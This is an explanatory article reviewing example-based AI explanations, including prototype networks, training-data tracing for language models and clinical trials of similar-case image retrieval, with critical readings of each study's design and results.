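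A neural network first turns each ten-second stretch of a 50-second recording into 255 numbers, giving 5 × 255 = 1,275 in all. The model then compares this list with 45 prototypes, which are lists of the same length. There are five for each class, and one for each of the 15 possible pairs of classes, because some recordings really do fall between two patterns. The similarity to a prototype is

$$s = 64 \cos\alpha,$$

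where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two lists, treated as directions in space. It is 64 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each prototype also has a connection to every class, initially 1 for its own class or classes and −1 for the rest, which training then adjusts. The score for a class is the sum over all prototypes of similarity times connection. With the initial connections, a recording whose angle to a seizure prototype has a cosine of 0.8 would gain 51.2 points for seizure and lose 51.2 points for each of the other classes. A final step turns the six scores into probabilities.

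The prototypes are learned during training, which moves recordings closer to prototypes of their own class and further from those of other classes. At intervals, training replaces each prototype with the representation of the most similar real recording, chosen from 10,641 that at least 20 experts had labelled. The software can therefore show a doctor an actual EEG for each prototype.

Barnett and colleagues started from an existing opaque network and built the explanation into the model. The resulting model was slightly more accurate, averaging 0.91 on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1, compared with 0.89 for the original.

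They also claim "perfect fidelity" for the explanations, because the similarities and connections that the software displays are the ones that produced the scores. There is no surrogate model, and adding up all 45 products gives the model's exact result. But users can't see most of that sum, because the screen shows only the three selected prototypes. In the user study it showed only one, next to a bar chart of the predicted probabilities.

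The similarity score is also opaque. It comes from 1,275 numbers with no names, and Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that only the final steps of the model are interpretable. A doctor knows that the model classed an EEG as a seizure because it was close to another one, but she has to guess how much the height of the waves or the gap between peaks affected the comparison.

Tang, Donnelly and colleagues (2025), in *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs*, partly address this in a model that detects signs of epilepsy. Its similarity measure combines the network's numbers with simple statistics of the signal, such as range and variance, and weights the electrodes separately. The model compares each new EEG with the nearest training recordings instead of a small set of prototypes. That makes a close match more likely, but the system has to store every training recording.

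### Choosing typical cases and the cases they miss

Prototypes can also summarise a whole dataset. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* that typical examples alone encourage people to overgeneralise. Their method, MMD-critic, therefore adds "criticisms", which are cases that the prototypes represent badly.

The method needs a similarity function $k$, which is high for two cases that resemble each other. It looks for a small set of prototypes whose distribution is as close as possible to that of all the data. A set scores higher when its prototypes resemble many cases and lower when they resemble each other. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) explains that the search starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds whichever case brings the two distributions closest together. Under certain conditions on $k$, this search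 achieves at least 63% of the best possible score.

To find criticisms, the method calculates for each case $x$

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x, z_j),$$

which is its average similarity to all $n$ cases minus its average similarity to the $m$ prototypes. A large positive value means that the data contain many cases like $x$ but the prototypes do not. In the hospital's records, this could happen to patients with asthma if none of the prototypes had it. A large negative value means that the prototypes give cases like $x$ too much prominence. MMD-critic picks cases where $f$ is far from zero in either direction, with an extra term that favours variety. For one breed of dog, the criticisms included photographs of dogs in costumes.

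In a pilot study, people had to assign a new photograph of an animal to one of six groups. They were right 87.5% of the time when they saw prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 56% with all the images and 55% with randomly chosen examples. Jitkrittum (2017), who reproduces these results in slides on the paper, notes that there were only three or four participants. The advantage of adding criticisms could easily be chance. Adding them also increased the time people took per question from 1.04 to 1.37 minutes. The task was about groups of images, not a model's predictions. Prototypes chosen this way would show a doctor what the hospital's patients were like, which may differ from what the model learned about them.

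### What reaches the screen

Even with a fixed measure, a designer has to decide how many cases to show. Suppose seven of the ten patients nearest to the 71-year-old died. Showing the doctor one record would hide the proportion, while showing all ten would reveal it but take longer to read. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, list the choice between one neighbour and three as an open question. They also suggest that when a case has more than 30 features, the software could show only the five most predictive. That makes two patients easier to compare, but it can hide an important difference between them.

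The designer also chooses which classes the cases come from. ProtoPMed-EEG can display the three nearest prototypes regardless of class, or the nearest prototype from each of the three highest-scoring classes. If all three nearest prototypes are seizures, the first setting makes a seizure look certain, while the second still shows the doctor an alternative. Software that retrieves cases only from the predicted class will produce a supporting example for every prediction, including the wrong ones, whereas adding a nearest unlike neighbour also shows a similar case from another class.

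Finally, each case can come with its true outcome, the model's prediction for it, or both. With both, the doctor can see whether the model was right about similar patients. If it had predicted low risk for patient B, who died, she would have some reason to distrust its low-risk predictions for people like him. ProtoPMed-EEG shows the experts' votes and the model's prediction for each prototype. But its prototypes all come from the training data, where a model is usually more accurate than on new cases.

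### Tracing a language model's words to its training text

For a language model, the past cases are the documents it was trained on. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches for word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its training data. For one of the open OLMo models, the training data consists of 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

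The system first finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear verbatim somewhere in the data, without running past the end of a sentence. A presorted index makes this fast, as alphabetical order does in a dictionary. The system then keeps the stretches least likely to occur by chance, which tend to be long and contain rare words. For an answer of 450 tokens, it keeps up to 23. For each stretch, it retrieves up to ten documents, merges overlapping results, and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer. The search takes about 4.5 seconds on average.

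A match proves that those words were in the training data. In one example, the user could open a web page containing the same words as the model's claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. People can then check the claim against its possible source and judge how reliable that source is. But a false sentence will also match if somebody once published it. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. The model might have produced the same sentence without a given document, for instance if thousands of others contained the same fact in different words.

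Matches may also cover the less important parts of an answer. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to answers about moral dilemmas, 86% of the matched tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% were in the decision. Decisions are short, which probably explains some of the difference, but a user would still have learned little from the matches about where the decision came from.

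Failing to find a match in the training data is only weak evidence that the model wrote something new. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a piece of code leaves only short matches that many documents share, so OLMoTrace no longer ranks the true source first. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) found no exact match in the training data for 30% to 60% of the passages it studied, even though the model had produced them with great confidence.

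Other tools search for text with similar meaning instead of identical words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that retrieves training text using its own internal representation, but explicitly makes no claim that the text influenced the output. Influence estimates are meant to identify training text that did, but Liu and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens.

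The choice of method matters as much here as it did for patients A and B. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models and five tasks. Methods based on gradients, internal states, separate text-comparison models and shared words agreed little about which documents mattered. The disagreement varied by task but was similar across models, so it seems to come mainly from the methods themselves.

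## Trials of similar cases with clinicians

Doctors who are unsure of a diagnosis often look for a similar case whose diagnosis is known. In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) worked with three pathologists over several months and found that the pathologists searched textbooks and websites for pictures resembling the tissue they were examining. The pathologists particularly wanted to see similar images with other diagnoses, in case they had missed one. *Mind the gap*, a review of image retrieval by Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues (2026), reports that radiologists also look for similar cases. But hospital archives usually let them search only for words in old reports, which are often incomplete.

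Supporters of content-based image retrieval argue that it suits doctors, who already reason from remembered cases and can check by eye whether a retrieved image resembles the patient's. If the retrieved image comes with a confirmed diagnosis, it should help them reach the right one. Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, cite research in psychology and education in which examples helped people solve problems and understand complex ideas. That research doesn't establish that examples chosen by a computer improve a doctor's diagnoses, and trials with clinicians have had very mixed results.

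### A prediction about skin cancer

Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval with Deep Classification Features*, compared two ways of diagnosing skin lesions with a neural network trained to classify magnified photographs of them. The first took the diagnosis to which the network gave the highest probability. The second retrieved the images that the network represented most similarly to the new one and took the most common diagnosis among them. Sixteen retrieved images were enough to match the accuracy of the probabilities. Retrieval could also help the network recognise diseases it had not learned to classify. The researchers suggested that in everyday practice, retrieval might improve doctors' diagnoses more than probabilities would.

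Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler, with 13 co-authors, put this to the test in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020). Their 302 raters came from 41 countries. More than half were board-certified dermatologists, and most of the others were trainee dermatologists or general practitioners. Each batch contained 28 images, four for each of seven diagnoses. The raters diagnosed every image alone and then again with one of four kinds of help:

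- the network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- its probability that the lesion was malignant
- similar images with known diagnoses
- the percentage of earlier human raters who had chosen each diagnosis.

The network's seven probabilities raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, and the percentages from human raters also helped. Neither the retrieved images nor the single probability of malignancy improved accuracy. Raters took an average of 16.5 seconds with the retrieved images and 4.6 seconds with the seven probabilities. They could enlarge any retrieved image, but they did so less often as the trial went on.

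The researchers argue that help should suit the task. A rater choosing among seven diagnoses can read the most likely one directly from seven probabilities, but has to infer it from resemblances when shown similar images. They add that they tested only one form of retrieval and that another might help.

In this form, it probably mattered a great deal that the software always showed the four most similar images for each of the seven diagnoses. In the 2018 study, retrieval had been accurate because the most common diagnosis among the retrieved images tended to be correct. In the trial, every diagnosis appeared four times, so raters could learn nothing from counting and had to compare up to 28 images with the lesion by eye. The trial was therefore a fairly direct test of visual comparison, which did not help raters.

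The probabilities also had limited success. On its own, the network had an average accuracy of 77.7% across the seven diagnoses, and raters who saw its probabilities did about as well as the network alone. When they changed a diagnosis, they almost always switched to the network's top choice. In a follow-up with 155 raters, the researchers altered some probabilities to favour a wrong diagnosis. The median gain of 9.5% became a median loss of 6.3%, and experts were misled too. Nobody ran the same test with misleading similar images. Although retrieval didn't help when the network was right, it might have done less harm than the probabilities when the network was wrong.

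### Six neighbours and their labels

Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, got a very different result with images from the same public collection. Their participants were one dermatologist with more than 25 years of experience and eight trainees, all at the University Hospital Zurich. Each participant diagnosed 100 images and, after a day's break, diagnosed them again upside down, each shown with the six most similar images and their diagnoses.

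Average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%. The participants corrected 224 mistakes and changed 20 right answers to wrong ones. They wrongly diagnosed melanoma 81 times, down from 171, and missed 14 of 64 melanomas, down from 21.

In this trial, the software chose the six nearest images regardless of diagnosis and marked each diagnosis with a coloured border. If five of the six were ordinary moles, a doctor could answer "mole" without comparing any pictures. A program that followed the majority would have been right 89.2% of the time, and only two of the nine participants did better. It is unclear whether the participants learned something from the pictures or just counted the borders.

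The mix of images also made it easier to improve participants' accuracy. Almost 80% of the test images were ordinary moles, so giving that answer every time would have scored well above the participants' unaided average. The retrieved images may have helped partly by showing participants how common moles were in this collection. Raters in the 2020 trial could not have benefited in this way, because each diagnosis was equally common.

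The majority of the six labels was wrong in only about 97 of the 900 readings, so the participants had many more chances to be helped than to be misled. Still, in 12 of the 20 cases where they abandoned a right answer, they switched to a wrong majority label, which is over-reliance. Gassner and colleagues also had no group that looked at the images twice without help, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look, though that is unlikely to account for all 22.7 percentage points.

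The EEG study by Barnett and colleagues leaves a similar doubt about what the users learned from. Its eight users included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties, none of them an EEG expert. They classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with help and once without. Some had the help first and others second, which is a better design than a fixed order. Accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it, and the improvement was significant for all eight users. They took about 32 seconds per recording with help and 25 without.

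However, much of the gain could have come from the bar chart of probabilities next to the prototype. In the 2020 skin trial, probabilities alone raised accuracy by 13 percentage points. Barnett and colleagues also chose recordings on which the experts largely agreed. These recordings were probably easier for the model too, in which case the users rarely had to recognise a bad prediction.

### Retrieval alongside a radiologist's usual sources

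A radiologist who is unsure can already consult a book or a website, so a retrieval tool has to improve on those. In *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system*, Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues (2022) let eight radiologists use any source they liked while reading chest CTs, nearly all from patients with diffuse lung disease. Each radiologist read 27 of the study's 108 scans without the tool and, 9 to 15 months later, a different 27 with it.

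The radiologist searched by marking a region of the scan. The software suggested the three most likely of 19 visual patterns, such as honeycombing, and showed similar scans for each. It also listed possible diagnoses with links to Radiopaedia, an online reference work, so the similar scans were only part of the help.

Reading time fell by 31.3%, adjusted for the reader and for whether the reader had looked anything up. The unadjusted average fell by 20%, from 279 to 222 seconds. By the second phase the radiologists had about a year's more experience and knew the procedure, which may explain part of the fall. Some of the researchers list the company that makes the tool among their affiliations.

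The study's abstract gives an "overall" accuracy of 42.2% with the tool and 34.7% without it, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.083). But those figures cover only the readings in which the radiologist looked something up. Across all readings, accuracy hardly changed:

| Correct diagnoses | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Looked something up | 33 of 95 (34.7%) | 65 of 154 (42.2%) |
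| Looked nothing up | 64 of 121 (52.9%) | 35 of 60 (58.3%) |
| All readings | 97 of 216 (44.9%) | 100 of 214 (46.7%) |

Accuracy rose by more than five percentage points in each of the first two rows but by less than two overall. The likely reason is that the tool made looking things up so easy that radiologists did it for scans they would previously have diagnosed without help. Those scans were probably easier than the ones they had always looked up, but harder than the ones they still diagnosed without help. Moving them from the second row to the first would raise the accuracy in both rows even if nobody's diagnoses improved.

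*Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (Rumberger, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger trial at the Charité hospital in Berlin. It tested a tool that ranked possible diseases by how closely their images resembled the patient's scan. Thirty-six radiologists read MRI scans of tumours and other lesions in and around the eye, which are rare enough that 28 of them had little or no experience with such scans. Each read four cases with the tool and four without, and half of them started with the tool. They could use Google, Radiopaedia and other references throughout. A specialist graded the diagnoses without knowing which were made with the tool, and counted a diagnosis as correct if it would have led to the right treatment.

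The radiologists were right in 91 of 144 readings without the tool (63.2%) and 106 of 144 with it (73.6%). This difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Average reading time was almost the same, at 260 seconds without the tool and 257 with it.

Rumberger and colleagues emphasise a larger difference. Radiologists who used only their usual references were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those who used only the retrieval tool and 83.3% for those who used both. But the radiologists chose what to consult, which creates the same problem as in the lung study. When they didn't have the tool, they looked nothing up in 43 readings, mostly because they recognised the disease at once, and the comparison leaves out these easy readings. It leaves out only 11 readings from when they had the tool. The ten-point difference is based on every reading, so it is the better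 estimate of what a hospital would gain by installing the tool.

The tool seems to have done harm in some cases. Accuracy rose for 21 of the 48 patients, stayed the same for 18 and fell for nine. For three of those nine, two out of three radiologists were right without the tool and none out of three were right with it. With so few readers per patient, some falls would happen by chance. But Rumberger and colleagues acknowledge that doctors could mistake a misleading match for strong evidence, and suggest showing how reliable the retrieved images are.

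Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, report that the accuracy of two trainee radiologists reading lung scans rose from 35.7% to 53.6% with the system, but the two figures come from different patients. On the same 14 patients, the trainees together made 10 correct diagnoses out of 28 without the system and 13 with it. One trainee improved from five correct diagnoses to eight, and the other made five both times.

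An experienced radiologist in the same study rated the tool relevant to the decision in 27 of 28 cases, while the trainees did so in about half of the cases where they used it. Böttcher and colleagues had expected the trainees to benefit most, and suspect that the trainees found the retrieved scans harder to interpret. If so, using the tool may require some of the expertise it is meant to replace. However, the ratings are only opinions about usefulness, and one expert's ratings are limited evidence.

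Böttcher and colleagues used a retrieval system built into commercially available software from Siemens Healthineers, so Spada and colleagues seem to be wrong that no commercial retrieval system exists for clinical radiology.

Other studies of lung scans have found clearer gains. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, describes an experiment by Choe and colleagues in which eight physicians diagnosed 80 cases before and after seeing the three most similar scans. Rumberger and colleagues give the accuracy as 46.1% without the similar scans and 60.9% with them. Spada and colleagues list another experiment, with nine readers and 100 scans, in which showing readers the three most similar scans and their classifications improved both accuracy and agreement between readers.

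Rumberger and colleagues note that Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues (2021) and Haubold and colleagues found even larger gains, but both groups compared retrieval with no assistance at all. A doctor with internet access would probably gain less. Haubold and colleagues also found that retrieval increased reading time by 22% at first, and by 7% once readers knew the software.

### Letting pathologists adjust the search

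Pathologists' judgment of what makes two images similar often differs from a program's measure of similarity. One pathologist who worked with Cai and colleagues wanted the software to ignore inflammation and compare everything around it. If the measure is fixed, a pathologist can only keep scrolling through the results.

Cai and colleagues therefore built SMILY, a tool for searching tissue images that lets pathologists adjust the search in three ways. They can crop the image to search for a single gland, for example. They can pick out useful results and ask for more like them, and the software then averages the lists of numbers that represent those images and searches again with the average. They can also move a slider to ask for more or less of a medical feature, such as fused glands.

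The slider works because the software represents each image as a point in a space with 128 dimensions. Given some images with fused glands and some without, a simple classifier can find the direction $v$ in this space that leads from one group to the other. About 20 labelled images were enough for a good approximation. If $q$ is the patient's image, setting the slider to 0.5 makes the software search around

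$$q' = q + 0.5v$$

instead, where images with fused glands are more common.

Twelve pathologists used SMILY for three prostate images and an ordinary ranked grid of similar images for three others. Cai and colleagues chose images on which earlier pathologists had disagreed. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the images they found with SMILY as more useful for diagnosis (4.7 against 3.7) and were more willing to use it in their own practice (5.6 against 2.7). They also trusted SMILY more, but the choice of tool had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.55).

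Cai and colleagues describe this as no loss of accuracy, which is generous. With 36 readings per tool, the experiment could have missed a substantial loss or gain, and they say that detecting subtle differences would require a clinical trial. Every participant also had some form of retrieval, so the experiment can't show whether retrieval is better than no retrieval.

When the tool returned an unexpected diagnosis, some pathologists wondered whether they had overlooked something, so they cropped out the parts of the image they thought had skewed the results and searched again. If the unexpected diagnosis disappeared, the software was probably wrong. The argument for retrieval relies on this kind of checking, and an ordinary ranked grid gives doctors little opportunity for it.

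The same controls can also falsely reassure users. Some pathologists became more confident as each adjustment brought up more images with the diagnosis they already suspected. Pathologists distinguish grade 4 prostate cancer from grade 3 partly by how far the glands have fused, so one who suspects grade 4 and moves the slider towards fused glands will tend to see more grade 4 cancers, whatever the patient has. One participant worried that the search results would reflect their own interpretation. Cai and colleagues warn of confirmation bias and suggest that the software could point out searches the user has not tried.

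### What doctors make of neighbours that disagree

To study how doctors reason with similar cases, Suresh and colleagues asked 11 physicians and three medical students to think aloud while using a heartbeat classifier. It labels single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram as normal or as one of three irregular types. The classifier was right 98.3% of the time overall but only about 70% of the time for two of the rarer types.

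One display highlighted the parts of the heartbeat that the feature attribution method LIME scored as important. Another showed the 50 most similar heartbeats in the training data, with a count of each type, and let the participant overlay any of their curves.

When participants saw the highlights, they often convinced themselves to accept wrong predictions. Some abandoned their first assessment and searched the heartbeat for features that would justify the model's answer. They could better judge whether a prediction was reliable when they saw the neighbours. For instance, if 30 neighbours were of one irregular type and 20 were normal, a doctor could compare the two groups and find the part of the curve that separated them. She could then decide which group the patient's heartbeat belonged to, or order more tests if it could be either.

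Some neighbours looked almost identical but had different labels. The physicians who labelled the data had also seen the heartbeats before and after each one, but the model had not. Seeing such a pair, unlike seeing a percentage, gives a doctor reason to ask how the labels were assigned, and she might conclude that a single heartbeat is not enough for a diagnosis.

These are observations of how 14 people reasoned, and they don't establish that the neighbours led to more correct diagnoses.

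### Tools that pointed to a diagnosis

The tools that clearly improved accuracy all gave users a fairly direct hint about the answer. The hint was the most common label among six images in Zurich, a ranking of diseases in Berlin, and a bar chart in the EEG study. The 2020 skin trial offered no such hint, because the screen gave every diagnosis equal space. Röhrich and colleagues' tool was in between. It listed possible diagnoses, but it classified the scans by visual pattern, and its database did not yet include a confirmed diagnosis for each case. Röhrich and colleagues recommend adding confirmed diagnoses, and note that the tool Choe and colleagues tested already had them.

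Experience with the task may also matter, since the EEG users and most of the Berlin radiologists had little. But it can't easily explain the difference between the two skin studies, because unaided accuracy was nearly the same in both (63.6% and 62.2%).

If similar cases help doctors mainly by hinting at the diagnosis, retrieval is largely another way of giving them a prediction, and it should mislead them when most of the retrieved cases have the wrong diagnosis. The images might still protect doctors, as the argument for retrieval implies, if they can see that the matches are poor. To find out, researchers could show one group only the diagnoses of the nearest cases and another group the same diagnoses with the images, and compare how often each group followed the majority diagnosis when it was wrong. None of these trials made that comparison.

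## Why a similar case can mislead

A doctor who is guided by the diagnoses of retrieved cases is relying on a very small sample. Suppose the software shows her the three archived skin lesions most similar to her patient's, and all three were malignant, but only 55 of the 100 most similar were. Seeing only the three, she might well conclude that her patient's lesion is almost certainly malignant too.

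### Small samples and unusual archives

If the order of resemblance within those 100 lesions carries no further information, the nearest three amount to a random draw. The chance that all three are malignant is then

$$\frac{55}{100} \times \frac{54}{99} \times \frac{53}{98} \approx 16\%.$$

The chance that all three are benign is about 9%. So for about a quarter of such patients, all three cases have the same diagnosis, even though the patient's own lesion is almost as likely to be benign as malignant. Three benign cases are the more dangerous result, because the doctor might send home a patient whose lesion is more likely than not to be malignant.

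Very close matches sometimes deserve more weight than distant ones, so the larger group isn't always the better guide. But the software can show both, by printing "55 of the 100 most similar lesions were malignant" under the three pictures. The heartbeat display that Suresh and colleagues tested similarly showed a count of each type among 50 neighbours.

Even the 55% depends on how common malignancy is in the archive. Suppose the hospital mostly photographs lesions it is about to remove, so 40% of the archived lesions are malignant, compared with only 5% of the lesions this doctor examines. The odds of malignancy among the neighbours are 55 to 45, or 1.22. The odds in her clinic (5 to 95) are 0.079 times the odds in the archive (40 to 60), so the odds for her patient are 1.22 × 0.079 = 0.096, a probability of about 9%. This correction assumes that malignant lesions look the same in the archive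 and the clinic, and that benign ones do too. A doctor can't make it unless the software shows her how common each diagnosis is in the archive.

Prototypes can hide more than neighbours do, because an algorithm picks them for being typical. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo tried to counter this by adding criticisms (cases that the prototypes represent badly). Their small pilot study with animal photographs is weak evidence that this works. Criticisms raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, but the standard deviations, which Jitkrittum reproduces, were 20 points with criticisms and 41 with prototypes alone. One of the paper's reviewers said that randomly chosen criticisms might have worked as well. Another objected that the paper compared the method with other ways of finding prototypes but not with existing ways of finding outliers.

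The pilot also didn't test overgeneralisation directly. Participants sorted randomly chosen photographs, most of which presumably showed animals typical of their group. Someone who overgeneralises from prototypes would do well on typical animals and badly on unusual ones, so a direct test would have to count errors on the unusual ones separately.

### Similar to the network, different to the eye

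A doctor can check a match by eye only if the software measures similarity much as she judges it. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this on ProtoPNet, a prototype network that compares small patches of a photograph with patches from training images and gives explanations of the form "this bird's head looks like that bird's head". They argue that such an explanation works only if patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to people, and the other way round. They found exceptions in both directions.

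The network turns each patch into a list of numbers and computes the similarity

$$s = \log\left(\frac{d + 1}{d + \varepsilon}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two lists and $\varepsilon$ is a very small constant. The score is about 0.7 at a distance of 1. It reaches 4, which Hoffmann and colleagues describe as very high, at a distance of about 0.02. Any change to the pixels that shrinks $d$ raises the score, whether or not a person can see the change.

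In the first experiment, the researchers looked for such changes, altering each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, which was too little for people to see. In one example, the network then matched a prototype of a bird's head to a bird's stomach, with a higher score than it had given the real head. It still classified the bird correctly, so nobody could have detected the mismatch from the prediction alone.

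Few people will tamper with a patient's scan in this way, so the second experiment matters more for hospitals. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species as heavily compressed JPEG files, which leaves faint traces in the images. When they gave the trained network an uncompressed photograph of one of these species, the similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell, although the compressed and uncompressed versions looked alike to people. The network had apparently learned to use the compression traces, while its explanations still highlighted ordinary parts of the bird.

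Something similar could happen if a hospital sent its sickest patients to one scanner. The network might match two chest scans partly by the scanner's noise, but the doctor would see only two similar pairs of lungs. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that noise in MRI and ultrasound images could have this effect, and point out that such flaws are much easier to notice in pictures of birds. Training the network on altered images made it more robust but less accurate.

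*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested how nearly 1,000 participants judged such explanations. It covered two methods that use prototypes (ProtoPNet and a tree-shaped relative, ProtoTree) and two that use heat maps. When participants saw one prediction at a time, they found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, participants saw four predictions for the same image, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one. They were right about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Their ratings of how similar the matched patches looked also differed from the networks' scores.

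The participants were not bird experts, and the researchers hid the species names to keep prior knowledge out of the results. An ornithologist might have done better. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these networks reach a prediction. It also objects that people's fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable.

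These are fair points, but Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because the full versions are complicated. A full ProtoPNet explanation of one prediction has ten prototypes, each with a source image, a heat map, a score and a weight. ProtoTree has 511 decision points, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies. If people can use an explanation only after researchers have removed most of it, the full version is unlikely to help a busy doctor. Participants still liked having explanations, and wanted a model to be between 6.2 and 10.9 percentage points more accurate before they would give them up.

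Newer networks are designed to bring the two kinds of similarity closer together. The prototypes in *Engram Memory Network* (2026) resembled the query image 17% more closely than those of the best earlier network, averaged over five datasets, by automatic measures designed to approximate human perception. The paper says that human judgements would have been the ideal test but were infeasible at that scale. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a method for finding and splitting prototypes that match parts that don't resemble one another.

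*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) assigns each patch of an image to exactly one of 1,024 learned parts, such as a wheel or a dog's nose, and uses at most 16 parts per image. A separate code records what kind of wheel or nose it is. Accuracy on a standard set of photographs was 83.2%, compared with 83.4% for the original network. The parts were more consistent from image to image than those of methods that rely on language, and a user study confirmed this.

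Consistency makes it easier to learn what a part stands for, but a network can identify every part correctly and still make the wrong prediction. A consistent part also need not match a concept that the reader would recognise. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) warns that networks that learn parts without any guidance about concepts may pick up recurring visual patterns instead.

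### Judging a match takes knowledge

Even if a network and an expert agree on which cases are similar, a beginner may not be able to see the similarity. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) showed this with handwritten digits. The 96 participants, all native English speakers, judged whether a neural network had classified each digit correctly, and saw the three most similar training images with every prediction. Half the digits were the familiar Arabic ones, and half were from Kannada, an Indian script.

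| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions recognised as right | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong predictions recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of the cases when the prediction was wrong (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |

Participants missed more than half of the errors in the unfamiliar script, yet rated the similar cases fairly helpful. They spent no longer on those errors than on errors in familiar digits (about 15 seconds each). Someone who grew up with Arabic digits knows that a 2 may have a loop at the bottom and an 8 must have a closed one at the top, but a beginner doesn't learn which variations are allowed in a Kannada digit from three examples of it.

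Ford and Keane conclude that the examples did not improve people's ability to find errors in Kannada. The experiment can't establish that, because every participant saw examples. The difference between the scripts is convincing, though, since the same people judged both and the researchers had matched the images for how closely they resembled their class. A medical student looking at retrieved MRI scans may be in the same position as the Kannada beginners. That would fit Böttcher and colleagues' suspicion that their trainees had trouble interpreting the retrieved lung scans.

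The usual way of choosing neighbours may make errors harder to spot. When the network in Kenny and Keane's example misclassified a 6 as a 0, the nearest zeros also looked like sixes, so the match seemed good. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) describes a method that chooses more typical examples. It takes the pixel-by-pixel median of all training images in the predicted class as the standard for that class, and uses two feature attribution methods to identify the regions that matter most for the class. It then shows the three training images that differ least from the standard in those regions. If the network has misclassified a 6 as a 0, the reader sees three ordinary zeros, and the mismatch is obvious.

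In a test with 98 people and a set of Kannada digits, half of which had been misclassified, those who saw the typical examples judged 70% of predictions correctly, compared with 65% for those who saw ordinary nearest neighbours. They also took less time, 12.9 seconds per digit instead of 15.7. They agreed less with wrong predictions (2.49 against 2.83 on a five-point scale) but no less with right ones. Ratings of trust and helpfulness did not differ, so asking people which version they preferred would not have revealed the improvement.

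Examples chosen this way are closer to prototypes than to similar cases. On average, they were further from the digit in question than ordinary neighbours. Such examples suit digits, because most images of the same digit look alike. But a rare form of melanoma does not look like a typical one, and a doctor shown three typical ones might reject a correct diagnosis. Ford and Keane tested the method on only one set of clean, centred images, and they recommend trying it in clinical settings.

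### Who confirmed the diagnosis

A doctor may match two images perfectly and still go wrong if the archived diagnosis is incorrect. Spada and colleagues therefore want retrieved cases to have documented follow-up and a diagnosis confirmed by tissue samples, microbiology, genetic tests or another accepted standard.

If one archived diagnosis in ten is wrong, and the mistakes are independent, three retrieved cases have a 27% chance of including at least one mistake. Mistakes with a common cause are worse. Suppose radiologists tend to read a certain harmless scar as a tumour, and the archived diagnoses come from their reports. For a patient with such a scar, all three retrieved cases will then be labelled as tumours. A model trained on the same reports will also predict a tumour, and the doctor will take the matching cases as confirmation of the prediction.

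Restricting the archive to lesions with a biopsy result would correct most of these labels, but it would also skew the sample, because doctors mainly biopsy the lesions that worry them. This is one way an archive can end up with 40% of its lesions malignant. Software could instead keep all the cases and note how each was diagnosed.

Similarity also depends on what the doctor wants to know. According to Spada and colleagues, the shape of a lesion matters most for diagnosis, its change over time for judging a treatment, and its location and urgency in an emergency. A tumour that has shrunk by half and one that has doubled may look identical on today's scan. Current systems generally combine everything into one measure, and Spada and colleagues write that none lets a clinician choose the kind of similarity when searching. (The sliders that Cai and colleagues built for pathologists come fairly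 close.)

### Convincing cases and wrong answers

People may also find a prediction more convincing merely because a case accompanies it. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) ran two experiments in which 349 people rated the correctness of a network's classifications of handwritten digits on a scale from 1 to 5. Some saw the three nearest training images, and others saw three unrelated digits. The similar cases raised the ratings of wrong classifications from 1.62 to 1.82 in one experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the other, but did not change the ratings of correct ones.

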